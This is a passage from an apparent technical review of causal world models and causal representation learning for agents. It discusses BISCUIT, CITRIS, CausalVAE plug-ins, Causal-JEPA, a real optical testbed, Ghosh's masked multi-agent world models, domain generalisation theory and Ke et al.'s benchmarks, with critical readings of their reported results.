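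These scores show that a separate decoder can find a variable in the latents, but not that an agent uses it. The decoder learns from the true values after the representation has been trained, while the agent's planner might rely on other latents. In the Sokoban study, Bush and colleagues had to alter the agent's internal plans to show that they affected its behaviour, and the same kind of test would be needed here. Averages can also hide errors that matter for a task. If an object's position is spread evenly from −2 to 2, an R² of 0.98 still allows a typical error of about 0.16, which could make a robot's gripper miss.

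Lippe and colleagues did alter the latents in another test. They combined some latent variables from one image with the rest from a second and decoded the result. A separately trained network checked whether the new image had the right properties. On a scale where random guesses score 1 and perfect images score 0, CITRIS-NF averaged 0.07 and the VAE version 0.21. This shows that changing the recovered variables has roughly the intended effect on the image, although no agent acted on them.

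### BISCUIT: learning when the targets are unknown

A robot usually has a record of its actions but not of which variables they affected. *BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) therefore drops the requirement for known targets. It receives images and a description of each action, such as where a robot arm touched the scene. It assumes that each variable has two mechanisms, one for when the agent interacts with it and another for when it doesn't, and that an unknown binary switch selects between them. The switch can depend on the previous state, since an arm moving to the left hits a cup only if the cup is there.

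The carts show why binary switches help. Suppose that pushing a cart raises its expected position by 1. Relative to no push, the possible changes are:

| Carts pushed | A | B | S | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A and B each take two values, so one switch can explain each of them. S and D each take three values, which a single switch can't produce. The model can therefore reject S and D without data on which cart anyone pushed.

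This works only if the variables have distinct interaction patterns. If the agent always pushed both carts or neither, the carts' switches would be identical. With more than two variables, the effect of an interaction must also vary enough, either in how it changes the variable's distribution or in how it depends on the previous state. When the switches don't depend on the previous state, K variables can require as few as ⌊log₂ K⌋ + 2 different actions, where the brackets mean rounding down. A hundred variables could need as few as eight, provided that each action affects a suitable combination of variables.

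BISCUIT uses two small networks for each latent. One predicts the switch from the action and the previous latents, and the other predicts the latent's next value from the previous latents and the switch. BISCUIT doesn't need to be given the exact number of variables, because it can use more latents than necessary and the extra ones should stay empty. Once it has found the variables, ordinary independence tests can recover the graph, since the graph's arrows can only run from one time step to the next. The *BISCUIT UAI Poster* also describes a version that applies a normalizing flow to an autoencoder's latents, as CITRIS-NF does.

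### Planning with the recovered variables

In *Language Agents Meet Causality*, Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues (2024) test whether good recovery scores lead to better decisions. They use the flow version of BISCUIT as a world model for a language-model agent and describe actions in words, such as "you toggled the cyan traffic light". They train a decoder on a small set of labelled images to turn the recovered variables into a written description of the state. The language model LLaMA 3 proposes actions, the world model predicts their results, and a search procedure compares the resulting plans.

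Gkountouras and colleagues used two simulated environments. GridWorld is an 8-by-8 grid with vehicles, obstacles and traffic lights, where cars can move without any action by the agent. iTHOR is a three-dimensional kitchen where the agent can open, toggle, pick up and put down objects. In the baseline, LLaMA 3 also served as the world model, and its prompt included a written description of the environment and two relevant examples. The table gives the share of plans that reached their goal.

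| Environment | Maximum steps needed | BISCUIT-based model | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld | 2 | 95% | 20% |
| GridWorld | 4 | 73% | 11% |
| GridWorld | 6 | 46% | 8% |
| GridWorld | 8 | 42% | 6% |
| iTHOR | 2 | 58% | 25% |
| iTHOR | 4 | 44% | 11% |

The BISCUIT-based model also predicted states much more accurately. After eight actions in GridWorld, it still predicted the correct state in 75.8% of cases, compared with 0.5% for the language model alone.

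This shows that a planner can use the recovered variables, which R² doesn't measure, but not that their causal structure caused the improvement. The GridWorld model learned from up to a million images of that environment, while the baseline was given only two examples in a prompt. Gkountouras and colleagues argue that their comparison isolates the effect of causal understanding, but isolating it would require comparison with a world model trained on the same images without causal structure. The tests also kept each environment's rules unchanged, so they measured planning ability rather than robustness to a new mechanism.

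Two other results show that state recovery is difficult. In GridWorld, R² reached 0.99 with all one million images, but only 0.54 to 0.60 with 15,000, depending on how the researchers represented actions. In iTHOR, the BISCUIT-based model correctly predicted the result of picking up an object in only 43.1% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the language model alone. Gkountouras and colleagues attribute this partly to binary switches, which record only that an interaction occurred, and partly to treating an object's three coordinates as independent, when all three change at once as a robot picks it up.

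### Adding a causal module to existing world models

*CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* adds causal structure to an ordinary world model that already predicts well. The researchers freeze the trained model and train a module that turns its latents into variables connected by an acyclic graph, using the simulator's true state as guidance where available. They then freeze the encoder and the causal module and retrain the next-state predictor on a mixture of the old and new latents. The true-state labels make state recovery easier than in BISCUIT, which learns its variables without them.

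To test the model, the researchers change one variable in the simulator, such as the position of a planet-like body, and simulate the next image. The model predicts the result and ranks candidate futures by how well they match its prediction. The main score is how often the correct future ranks first. The gains were largest on the Physics benchmark, which simulates three bodies attracting one another. Across eight ordinary world models, the plug-in raised this score by an average of 102.5%.

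The average is a mean of eight percentage gains, and three models account for most of it. Their scores rose from between 10% and 11% to 24%, 41% and 41%. One model did not improve, and the median relative gain was about 41%. The average score rose from 12.4% to 23.7%, so even with the plug-in the models usually ranked a wrong future first. On the Chemistry benchmark, which uses colour-changing objects like those in CDL's tests, three of the eight models did worse on changed futures. Another improved from 13% to 27% on changed futures but fell from 99.5% to 16% at predicting ordinary next states.

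An ablation, in which the researchers removed one component at a time, raises more doubt about the role of the graph. For one Physics model, the score was 11.5% without the plug-in or its training procedure and 31.0% with both. It was still 27.7% when they bypassed only the causal module. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the training procedure, although the causal module raised accuracy on ordinary predictions from 80% to 91%. In the main results, the same type of model with the plug-in scored only 15%, which suggests that the score is very sensitive to training settings. The paired comparisons also used a single random seed.

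Despite the 31.0%, the mean reciprocal rank was slightly lower with the plug-in, at 52.2% compared with 53.0%. This score is the average over all predictions, where each counts as 1 if the correct future ranks first, ½ if it ranks second, and so on. With the plug-in, the model ranked the correct future first more often but ranked it lower when it missed. Both scores measure retrieval. No agent used the predictions to choose actions, so the benchmark can't show whether the plug-in makes behaviour more robust.

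### Dividing the scene into objects

Some researchers divide a scene into objects instead of trying to recover every causal variable. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) distinguishes this from causal modelling. Dividing the state into objects specifies its parts, while a causal model must also represent how interventions change those parts and how the effects spread through the relations between them. A model might represent two billiard balls separately and still fail to predict what happens when they collide.

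*Causal-JEPA* (2026) is designed to encourage such relations through training. It gives each object its own latent representation, hides some objects from the network and trains the network to predict their representations. To predict a hidden ball's representation, the network has to use what the other balls are doing. The method doesn't require pixel reconstruction or task-specific labels.

The model improved considerably at answering questions about visual scenes, especially about what would have happened in different circumstances. When used for planning, it performed about as well as models that divide images into patches, while using far fewer tokens (the pieces of input that a network processes). This is good evidence that object representations reduce the computation needed for planning. It is weaker evidence that they improve robustness, since the model only matched the performance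 of the patch-based models.

Hiding an object also differs from intervening on it. If wind moves two flags that don't touch, a network can predict a hidden flag from the visible one, but holding one still would not stop the other. An earlier title of the paper used the term "latent interventions", but the current one uses the more accurate "latent masking". *Causal-JEPA* acknowledges that its account of which objects influence one another still needs testing on data with known causal graphs, and that the model's performance depends on how well the encoder separates objects.

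### A test on a real optical system

Most successes in state recovery come from simulations that researchers designed to match their methods' assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) instead uses a physical device with known inputs. The device is a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera, several light sensors and two rotating polarising filters. The researchers control five variables: the brightness of the red, green and blue light, and the angles of the two filters, θ₁ and θ₂.

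The device resembles the cart example in that different states can produce the same measurement. The amount of light passing through the filters depends on the difference between their angles, roughly as cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), so angles of 10° and 40° let through as much light as angles of 50° and 80°. But reflections from the filter frames also create a halo at the edge of the image, which reveals each angle separately. An ordinary network trained with the correct answers could reliably recover all five variables from new images, so the images contained the necessary information.

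The researchers tested three methods, each from a different family. One of them, contrastive causal representation learning, uses data from separate interventions on each variable. It received 60,000 real images with inputs that followed its assumptions. The researchers also tested it on simulated images of the tunnel, produced from the same inputs but without random noise. Its mean correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect recovery, was 0.891 on the simulated images and 0.285 on the real ones. Its learned graphs differed from the true graph by 2 arrows on the simulated images and by an average of 7.6 on the real ones, and they varied greatly between training runs.

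Gamella and colleagues conclude that this method is highly sensitive to noise. The real light flickers about 2,000 times a second, the sensors add their own errors, and the filter angles affect the strength of both. The method assumes that a given state always produces the same image, and a violation barely visible in the images was enough to ruin the result.

Another method compares several views of the same system, such as an image and sensor readings. It failed to separate the two filter angles, even when one of its inputs was a sensor reading that almost perfectly matched θ₂. The third method was the version of CITRIS without a flow. Gamella and colleagues report that none of the three consistently recovered the variables and that most failed even on the simulated images.

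The tunnel is much simpler than a kitchen or a road, so a method that can't recover five variables there under controlled conditions is unlikely to recover the true state for a household robot. The experiment tests only the step from variables to observations, though, because the researchers chose the causal relations among the inputs. It also doesn't show that unstructured world models would fail on the same images. An agent can sometimes plan without recovering the true variables, as NFWM did in Flappy Bird. Poor state recovery is a more serious problem for a causal world model, because its graph is useful only if its variables correspond to parts of the environment that can change separately.

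### Returning to course after a disturbance

Recovering from a disturbance is a separate problem from recovering the true state. Suppose a car learns to drive from a human who always stays in the centre of the lane. If a gust pushes the car a metre to the right, it enters a state that the human never demonstrated. A small steering error can then take the car into a less familiar state and lead to a larger error.

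A latent world model can help without a causal graph. The designer can start imagined drives from off-centre positions, use the world model to predict the results of different steering actions, and reward the policy for returning to states like those in the human's recordings. This trains the policy to recover without putting a real car at risk. But the world model must predict correctly in states that are rare in its data.

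A simple lane model shows how this can fail. Suppose the car's next offset from the centre equals its current offset plus the steering minus the curve of the road. A perfect driver sets the steering equal to the curve, so the offset stays at zero. A model trained on this driver's data without the curve as an input will learn that steering has no effect on the offset. If a gust then pushes the car off centre, the model will predict that steering back won't reduce the offset.

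Adding the correct causal graph does not solve this problem by itself. An arrow from steering to offset represents an effect but not its size. As with the expert who always chose A = U, the model can't learn the size from the recordings, even if they include the curve. Recordings of a driver who sometimes drifts and corrects would provide the missing information, as would known equations for the car's movement.

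A graph could help more with the rest of the prediction. The gust changes the car's position in the lane but not how the brakes affect its speed. A masked model that ignores lane position when predicting speed will predict the same speed however unusual the new position is. An unstructured model's prediction might change, as happened in Wang and colleagues' tests with displaced objects.

### Detecting faulty sensors

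A world model can also help when the observations are wrong. The model predicts each reading before it arrives, and the reading's surprise is its negative log probability under that prediction. If the model predicts a speed of 20 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.5, a reading of 12 is 16 standard deviations away, so the agent can reject it and either continue with the predicted speed or rely on its other sensors. This requires only a probability for each reading, which an unstructured model can provide.

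The agent can't ignore its sensors for long, because prediction errors accumulate. If each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the uncertainty reaches 2 after 16 steps. Assuming that a surprising reading is false is also risky. When a car brakes on ice, its wheels may lock while the car keeps sliding. The wheel sensor will then correctly report a wheel speed of zero, contrary to the model's prediction. An agent that rejects the reading will miss its best evidence that the car is skidding.

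A causal graph could help the agent distinguish a broken sensor from a changed environment. A faulty wheel sensor affects only its own reading, while locked wheels also change how quickly the car slows and whether it responds to steering. If the car's motion sensor shows less braking than expected, the agent can use the graph to infer that the problem is probably in the wheels rather than the wheel sensor. An unstructured model could learn the same distinction from enough examples of skids and sensor faults, but a designer could write it into a graph before either occurred.

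## Causal graph, predictive model or varied data: what produces the robustness

An agent with a causal world model may cope with new conditions because of its causal graph, because it has a world model of any kind, or because its training data included actions that varied independently of their usual causes. Many experiments cannot separate these explanations, because methods that discover a graph also need varied data.

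### A world model without a graph

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand et al., 2021) compared model-free agents with MuZero, which plans with a learned model but has no causal graph. In games with randomly generated levels, planning, extra training on the observations themselves, and a greater variety of training levels all improved performance on unseen levels. The benefits were less consistent when a robot arm had to perform new tasks.

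Two earlier comparisons gave conflicting results. An unstructured world model outperformed the model-free agent SAC in all of Ding and colleagues' tests, but did much worse than SAC in Caron and colleagues' reversed-light test. A world model can help an agent learn when rewards are scarce, but errors in the model also carry over to the policy.

### Varying the data and the graph separately

Ghosh's preprint on multi-agent demonstrations is the most direct attempt to separate the effect of the graph from that of the data. It has no model-free agent, so it doesn't measure the value of prediction. It uses three simulated tasks:

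- In Two-Door, two agents on a grid must open a red door and then a blue one.
- In Navigation, between two and four agents move to their goals without colliding.
- In Give-way, two agents meet in a corridor too narrow for passing, so one has to wait in a recess.

The agents' actions are correlated because they share intentions that the world model can't observe. To weaken this correlation, Ghosh varies σ, the share of random actions, over five main levels from 0.01 to 0.99. The method then builds a masked world model from the data:

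1. Run PCMCI+, a causal discovery algorithm for time series. It tests whether an earlier variable still helps to predict a later one after accounting for the likely causes of both.
2. Discard any links between variables within the same time step. This assumes that physical effects take at least one step, and that shared intentions only coordinate simultaneous actions.
3. Turn the p-value of each remaining link into a weight between 0 and 1.
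4. Multiply the network's inputs by these weights, and train it to predict the next state.

The weight is 1/[1 + (p/α)^(1/κ)], where α is the significance threshold and κ controls how sharply the weight falls as p rises past α. If α is 0.005 and κ is 1, a p-value of 0.0005 gives a weight of 0.91 and a p-value of 0.05 gives 0.09.

The main baseline is an unstructured world model, an equally deep network with no mask, trained on the same data. Ghosh also tests a masked model with memory, a generative model that uses the graph internally, and two masked models trained only on nearly pure expert data. One of those two follows FOCUS.

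The hardest test is called adversarial, although it consists mainly of unusual starting positions. In Navigation, for example, each agent starts on the other's goal, and in Two-Door the red door is already open. The error score is the squared prediction error divided by the variance of the next state, so a model that always predicts the average next state scores 1.

### Better graphs and better predictions

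Both the discovered graphs and the predictions improved as σ rose. In Navigation, the error in the adversarial test fell by up to two orders of magnitude. Two-Door showed no such trend until Ghosh used about 24 times as much data.

Models with more accurate graphs tended to predict better. Across 1,240 trained models, the rank correlation between graph error and adversarial prediction error was 0.62 (an appendix gives 0.59). The correlation was calculated within groups of comparable models, because the tasks differ so much in scale that pooling all the models reverses its sign. The obvious explanation is that better graphs produce better predictions.

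Two checks contradict it. First, when each graph-free model was paired with the graph discovered from its training data, which the model never received, the correlation was 0.69, so it can't come from using the graph. Second, when Ghosh held σ fixed, the overall correlation fell to −0.01. More random data improved the graph and the predictions separately, so σ was a confounder.

The second check is less reliable than the first because the published details don't fit together. According to the appendix, each group contained models with the same intervention level, which would mean σ was already fixed before the adjustment. The appendix also reports correlations of −0.75 between σ and graph error and −0.48 between σ and prediction error. If these figures and the 0.59 described the same set of models, the standard formula would give a partial correlation of about 0.40, but they may come from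 different groupings.

In a direct comparison on matched data, a graph did not, on average, significantly improve three of the masked models, and it made the one with memory worse. But some individual differences were large. At σ = 0.99, the main masked model's error was about a tenth of the graph-free model's in both Give-way and Navigation. In Give-way, that advantage persisted with four times as much data.

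The most random data was not always best. In Give-way, when near-optimal agents generated the test data, models trained at σ between 0.25 and 0.5 were the most accurate. Error rose steeply at 0.99, where the training data contained almost no expert behaviour. The models predicted best in the kinds of states they had seen, which suggests that training data should cover the relevant states rather than simply be random.

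A table describing the training data raises a more basic doubt about which episodes came from experts. In Navigation with full observation, episodes labelled σ = 0.01 should show almost pure expert play, but they lasted an average of 499 of the 500 available steps and earned almost no reward, while those labelled σ = 0.99 finished in 181. In Two-Door, average reward was 0.11 at σ = 0.01 and 0.90 at σ = 0.99. Either the experts were very poor or the labels in this table are reversed. If the trained models' labels were also reversed, their results would favour expert data over random data. The comparison between masked and graph-free models would still hold, because both used the same data.

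### Why the graph had little to add

Ghosh's assumptions suggest the graph was not essential. The hidden intentions affect the next state only through the agents' actions, and the world model receives all those actions as input. Suppose two robots push a box, usually equally hard because they share a plan. A model that receives both pushes as input can learn each robot's contribution, as long as the robots sometimes push with different force.

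Ghosh proves the general version. Let H be the observed history, aᵢ one agent's action and b the actions of all the others. Then

P(next s | do(aᵢ), H) = Σ_b P(next s | aᵢ, b, H) P(b | H).

The model predicts the result for each combination of the other agents' actions and averages these predictions, weighted by how likely each combination is. This applies the condition Schulte and Poupart identified, under which ordinary prediction gives the correct interventional answer. It requires varied actions but no mask.

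The bound on the model's error has no term for the graph either. It limits how far the value of a policy in the learned model, V_model, can differ from its true value:

|V_model − V_true| ≤ [γR/(1 − γ)²] × [J/√(Nσ) + ε].

R is the largest possible reward in one step, γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before, and N is the number of recorded transitions. J grows with the number of states and actions and with the rarity of the least-visited state. ε is the network's approximation error.

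In the preprint's list of contributions, the error scales inversely with σ, but in the theorem it scales with the inverse square root of σ. Raising σ from 0.01 to 1 therefore reduces the first term in the second bracket by a factor of 10, not 100. Since N and σ appear only as a product, 100,000 transitions at σ = 0.01 give the same first term as 1,000 fully random ones. In the earlier regression example, precision also varied with the square root of σ when σ was small.

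The hundredfold fall in Navigation is consistent with this, because it was a fall in squared error, so the error itself fell tenfold. But the bound can't strictly explain that result, because it assumes a finite number of states and actions, while Navigation and Give-way are continuous. The proof also uses the expected number of visits to each state in place of the actual number, so the bound is better read as a guide to scaling than as a guarantee.

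### What the mask tests

The graph may also have had a weak effect because the masks closed off so little. The discovered mask kept 94% of the inputs open in Give-way, 98% in Navigation and about 73% in Two-Door, although the true structure of Navigation requires only 39% to 44%. Ghosh's mask also gives each input a single weight for all predictions, whereas CDL can hide an object's position when predicting its colour and still use it to predict the next position. The study therefore tests a weaker form of causal structure than CDL uses.

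A separate experiment of 1,200 runs compared the discovered mask with the true mask, a corrupted one and an all-open one that restricts nothing. In Navigation, the error with the true mask was 0.75 times the error with the discovered mask under full observation, and 0.90 times under partial observation. Better causal discovery would evidently help, but the gain would be far smaller than those Ghosh attributes to varied data. In Two-Door, every input matters to at least one prediction, so the true mask leaves every input open and is equivalent to using no graph. Under full observation, its error was slightly lower, at 0.96 times that of the discovered mask.

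To imitate serious errors in discovery, Ghosh softened 30% of the discovered mask's weights and flipped another 30%. The corrupted mask did worse than the all-open one in all six combinations of task and observation type. Its median error was 14% to 48% higher than the discovered mask's in five of them, and 51 times as high in partially observed Navigation (about 0.38, up from 0.008). The damage generally grew with σ, perhaps because a model trained on more informative data had more accuracy to lose.

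### Where the mask helped

Ghosh also tested the trained models on altered versions of the tasks without retraining them. The table gives the masked model's error under partial or noisy observation as a multiple of the graph-free model's error.

| Altered task | What changed | Masked ÷ graph-free |
|---|---|---|
| Stretched Two-Door | The room became larger | 0.53 in the part covered by training |
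| Rotated Two-Door | Horizontal and vertical directions swapped | No significant difference |
| Wrapped Two-Door | Walking into a wall leads to the opposite side of the room | 1.03 |
| Swapped doors | The blue door is open and the red one closed | 0.007 for the agents' own variables |
| Wider recess in Give-way | One part of the corridor became larger | 0.96 |

The preprint's main example of a useful graph is a ratio of 0.53, but that ratio comes from the familiar half of the stretched room, so it isn't evidence that the graph helps a model extrapolate. The pooled ratio for the same layout is 0.88.

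With full observation, the mask made predictions in the stretched room worse. Ghosh attributes this to the mask removing useful information. A correct mask shouldn't do this when the whole state is visible, because the true causes already contain everything that the other variables could add. The harm more likely came from errors in the mask or from its single weight per input. The mask helped when part of the state was hidden, even though in that condition a correct mask can remove useful clues, such as moving wipers that reveal unseen rain.

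The test with swapped doors is the best evidence that the graph contributes to robustness. In training, the agents always had to open the red door before the blue one, so the data never included the blue door open with the red one closed. All the models predicted the doors very badly. But the masked model's error for the agents' own variables was only 0.03, compared with 2.37 for the graph-free model, because the unfamiliar door states didn't disturb its other predictions. CDL was protected in the same way when Wang and colleagues moved irrelevant objects far from their usual positions. Training on every combination of open and closed doors might have protected the graph-free model too, but Ghosh didn't test this.

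A preliminary study of noughts and crosses also supports using masks. Two players who follow Ghosh's fixed strategy draw every game, so their records contain no missed blocks. After training on a million games with some random moves, models with the true causal mask predicted unfamiliar moves better than models without one, though the test contained only 52 hand-picked moves.

### New layouts and a new rule

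Varied data helped the models less on new layouts. On the rotated, mirrored and stretched versions of Two-Door, the median error was 1.9 times the error on the training layout for models trained at σ = 0.01, and 5.3 times for those trained at σ = 0.99. This happened with and without a mask. Ghosh concludes that random actions help a model learn how things move within one layout, but not in places it has never seen.

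The models trained on random data started from a much lower error, so these ratios don't show that random data made predictions on the new layouts worse. For the masked model with full observation and the smaller dataset, the error on the training layout was 1.04 at σ = 0.01 and 0.05 at σ = 0.99. Multiplying by the median ratios gives roughly 2.0 and 0.27 on the new layouts, which would still be a large advantage for random data. But an appendix gives an average ratio of 61 for the masked model at σ = 0.99, which would raise the second figure to about 3, so the conclusion depends on whether we use the median or the average.

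The wider recess gave a different result again, with varied data helping more than the mask. Without a mask, models trained at σ = 0.01 had errors 75 times larger in the newly opened area than in the rest of the corridor. With a mask, they were 36 times larger. Training on more varied data (σ = 0.5) almost eliminated the difference in both cases.

Changing the rule in the wrapped room left the error at about 1.0 times its original level for every σ. The new rule applies only when an agent walks into a wall. In a four-by-four room, an agent with a random position and direction that chooses randomly among the task's seven actions would do this about 4% of the time. The models had no way of knowing the new rule, so they must have been wrong on those steps, but the steps were too rare to change the overall error much. The result is therefore weak evidence about robustness to a change in the physics,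 although Ghosh treats it as a decisive control showing that unfamiliar coordinates cause the large errors and that the models' knowledge of movement is sound.

### Measuring uncertainty with a flow

Ghosh also examined whether it is possible to tell when the models are likely to be wrong. Ghosh froze a trained world model and trained a normalizing flow on its prediction errors. Adding samples from the flow to the model's prediction gives a range of possible next states, and the width of that range for each variable measures the uncertainty.

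For most models, the ranges widened on an unfamiliar transition, but only for a few variables. The median share of variables whose range grew by more than half was 14% for the masked model and 20% for the graph-free one. This selective widening could help an engineer see which part of a prediction to distrust. The masked model's ranges were 3.1 times as wide on the unfamiliar transition when σ was 0.01, 2.0 times as wide at 0.5 and no wider at 0.99.

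Ghosh calls this uncertainty calibrated, which would mean that the ranges match the size of the actual errors. The experiment measures only their width, using one familiar and one unfamiliar transition per environment. At σ = 0.99, the ranges may have stayed narrow because the transition was no longer unfamiliar, or because the flow failed to detect a problem. The flow learns from errors on the training data, so it isn't guaranteed to predict larger errors elsewhere. Ghosh acknowledges that a user can't tell from the model whether a new setting has a changed layout, where the model's accuracy may not carry over.

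### Causal features in prediction tasks

Ordinary prediction offers a simpler test of whether causal knowledge improves robustness. *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compares models that use only the likely causes of an outcome with models that use all the available features. The study used tables of real data on subjects such as health, employment and education, and tested each model in a domain it was not trained in. The models with all the features predicted better in both the original and the new domains.

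A small example shows how this can happen. Let X be a cause of a disease measure Y, and let S be a symptom:

Y = X + e, S = Y + n,

where X, e and n are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best prediction from the cause alone is X, and its average squared error is 1. The best prediction from both features is (X + S)/2, with an error of 0.5. The table shows what happens if neither model is retrained after a change.

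| Change | Error using the cause | Error using both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| Variance of the symptom's noise doubles | 1 | 0.75 |
| Variance of the symptom's noise rises to 5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Symptom reverses, S = −Y + n | 1 | 3.5 |
| Effect of the cause reverses, Y = −X + e | 5 | 1.5 |

The causal model's error stays at 1 however the symptom changes, but when the change is small, this is higher than the error of a model that uses the symptom. The causal model is also not robust to a change in how the disease arises. The symptom then becomes more useful, because it still reflects the patient's actual condition.

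Defenders of causal methods can therefore reply that Nastl and Hardt's domains may not contain the kind of shift the theory covers. In causal theory, predictions from causal features are stable when the mechanism behind the outcome stays fixed and other mechanisms change, possibly by a lot. Two real populations may differ only mildly, or may also differ in the outcome's mechanism, and the available features may omit some of the causes. The reply is sound, but it means that someone who chooses causal features needs a reason to expect large changes in the other features and little change in how the outcome arises.

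### Why ordinary training is hard to beat

The same pattern appears in domain generalisation, where a model trains on several domains and is tested on an unseen one. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that specialised methods have not consistently outperformed ordinary training when researchers select the models fairly. One of these methods is invariant prediction, which derives from causal theory and looks for a predictor that is optimal in every domain.

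They argue that the theory behind these methods usually assumes many diverse training domains, or knowledge of the test domain. One of their sufficient conditions for success explains the appeal of varied data. If the training domains together contain every combination of the causal and misleading factors, a model that is optimal in all of them will also be optimal in new domains. For the driver with a brake light on the dashboard, the data would have to show the light both on and off, with and without a pedestrian in the road. This approach doesn't need a causal graph, but real data rarely cover every combination.

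Vuong and colleagues also argue that specialised methods can discard information the model needs. A method that makes data from different domains look alike may erase a causal factor simply because it is more common in one domain. They find that ensembles, which combine several trained models, preserve more of this information, and report that they outperform ordinary training by a wide margin. Their analysis assumes that each training domain supplies unlimited data and that the domains together include every value of the causal factors. The second assumption fails in the unseen part of Ghosh's stretched room, so neither a mask nor ordinary training is guaranteed to work there.

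### When a few examples from the new domain are available

An agent can often collect a little data after its environment changes. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, ask when causal knowledge helps a learner make better use of such data. They study linear regression with many examples from an old domain and few from a new one. Causal knowledge supplies a list of feature sets whose relation to the outcome may have stayed the same, and the learner uses the new examples to choose among them.

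In their illustration, a model predicts skin cancer in a population whose skin tones differ from those in its training data. The causes of the disease form one safe set of features. Adding a particular symptom would improve the predictions if its relation to the disease is unchanged, which has to be checked using the new examples.

Whether new examples can identify the best candidate depends on the margin, which is how much worse the other candidates perform in the new domain. Kostin and colleagues prove that, with n new examples, a carefully designed method can succeed if the margin is about log(number of candidates)/n. If the margin is ten times smaller, that method needs about ten times as many examples, while simple cross-validation, which picks the candidate with the lowest error on held-out data, may need a hundred times as many.

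To get within ε of the best possible error with d features, a learner using only data from the new domain needs on the order of d/ε examples, while a learner with good candidates and large enough margins needs only about d. Ignoring constants, with 20 features and ε = 0.01, the first learner would need 2,000 examples and the second 20. The result also requires plenty of old data and a limited change in the distribution of the features.

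If the margin is too small, no method can reliably exploit the causal knowledge, even with only two candidates and unlimited data from the old domain. Large changes in mechanisms produce large margins, so causal knowledge helps most when the new domain differs greatly from the old one. This fits Nastl and Hardt's results if their domains differed only moderately. Kostin and colleagues add that ordinary training often wins on realistic benchmarks because the available domains may not reveal which features are invariant, and because the invariant features may predict the outcome poorly.

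Results from prediction tasks may still understate the value of causal structure to an agent. An agent that plans searches for actions its world model rates highly, so it may act on a correlation that isn't causal, as in the example of braking with the wipers. Acting on the correlation can create the conditions in which it fails, and the resulting error can be large. The same correlation may do little harm when a model only makes predictions from records, because a patient's symptoms, for example, aren't changed by a model's reliance on them.

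## Does a causal model make the agent act better?

A world model helps an agent only if it leads to better choices, and more accurate predictions don't guarantee that. Suppose action A would earn 10 and action B would earn 9. A model that predicts 15 for A and 14 for B is wrong by 5 for both, but an agent that relies on it will still choose A. A model that predicts 9.4 for A and 9.6 for B is wrong by only 0.6 for both, but the agent will choose B. Errors matter when they change the agent's choice, and average error doesn't measure how often that happens.

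Causal structure might therefore improve a model's predictions without improving the agent's behaviour. The tests of VCD and the CausalVAE plug-in measured only prediction. Three other studies also measured how well agents acted.

### Accurate rankings and poor plans

*Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) introduces small visual environments for testing whether world models learn causal structure. Each scene is an image of objects on a five-by-five grid. In the physics environment, heavier blocks push lighter ones. In the chemistry environment, colour changes spread from object to object through a graph, as in the tests of CDL. The experimenter can choose the graph's size, density and shape.

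Ke and colleagues compared four kinds of world model. An autoencoder and a VAE compress the whole scene into a single vector, while a graph neural network and a "modular" model keep a separate vector for each object. The modular model also has a separate network to predict each object's next state from all the objects. Such models need not contain an explicit graph to compare with the true one, so the researchers judged structure indirectly, through predictions and success at tasks. They trained the models on 1,000 sequences of random actions, which rules out confounding between the action and its result.

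The main prediction score was the share of cases in which the correct outcome ranked first among many candidates, as in the CausalVAE tests. To measure behaviour, the researchers froze each world model and trained a small network to predict reward from its latent states. The agent simulated every possible action and took the one with the highest predicted immediate reward. The same greedy rule reached 98% of goals with the true rewards, so short-sighted planning did not explain the agents' failures.

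The table shows results for three blocks whose shapes indicated their order of weight. The rankings are for predictions ten steps ahead, and the goals were states reached after ten random actions. "Reconstruction" means the model learned partly by redrawing the images. "Contrastive" means it learned to place its prediction near the true next state and away from unrelated states.

| World model | Training | Correct outcome ranked first | Goals reached |
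|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction | 91% | 18% |
| Modular | Reconstruction | 67% | 24% |
| Autoencoder | Contrastive | 44% | 36% |
| Modular | Contrastive | 66% | 70% |

The agent reached the fewest goals with the model that had the best rankings. The two modular models had almost identical rankings, but the agent reached nearly three times as many goals with one as with the other. The 70% success rate is an average over training runs with a standard deviation of 43 points, so the agent must have succeeded almost always in some runs and almost never in others.

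The mismatch appears even over a single step, so errors that build up over many steps can't fully explain it. In a version with five blocks, where darker blocks were heavier, the contrastive modular model ranked the correct outcome first 99.7% of the time after one step. Yet its agent reached only 28% of the goals that were one action away, compared with 22% for random actions. The small reward network may be partly responsible, because a latent state can contain every block's position in a form that such a network can't extract. A low success rate therefore doesn't prove that the world model failed to learn how the blocks behave.

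Ke and colleagues found a clearer fault in the ranking score. In their original chemistry environment, the objects started in random positions in each episode and stayed there. Five objects can occupy 25 squares in about 6.4 million ways, so two episodes almost never share an arrangement. A model could therefore pick out the correct outcome from the objects' positions alone, without learning how any colour affected another. The models ranked outcomes almost perfectly but did badly at the task. When the researchers used the same positions in every episode, the ranking scores fell sharply.

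The study still gives some support to structured models. The modular model reached the most goals in nearly all the chemistry tests, including those with long chains of cause and effect. Structured models also performed better with unfamiliar shades in the physics environment. With three blocks and contrastive training, the modular model ranked the correct outcome first in 46% of ten-step predictions and the graph network in 45%, compared with 19% for the autoencoder. But these are ranking scores, which had not reliably predicted success. The published version also used PPO, a model-free algorithm, with and without the encoders from the world models, although its main results compare the world models with one another.

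### A safety gain from an empty graph

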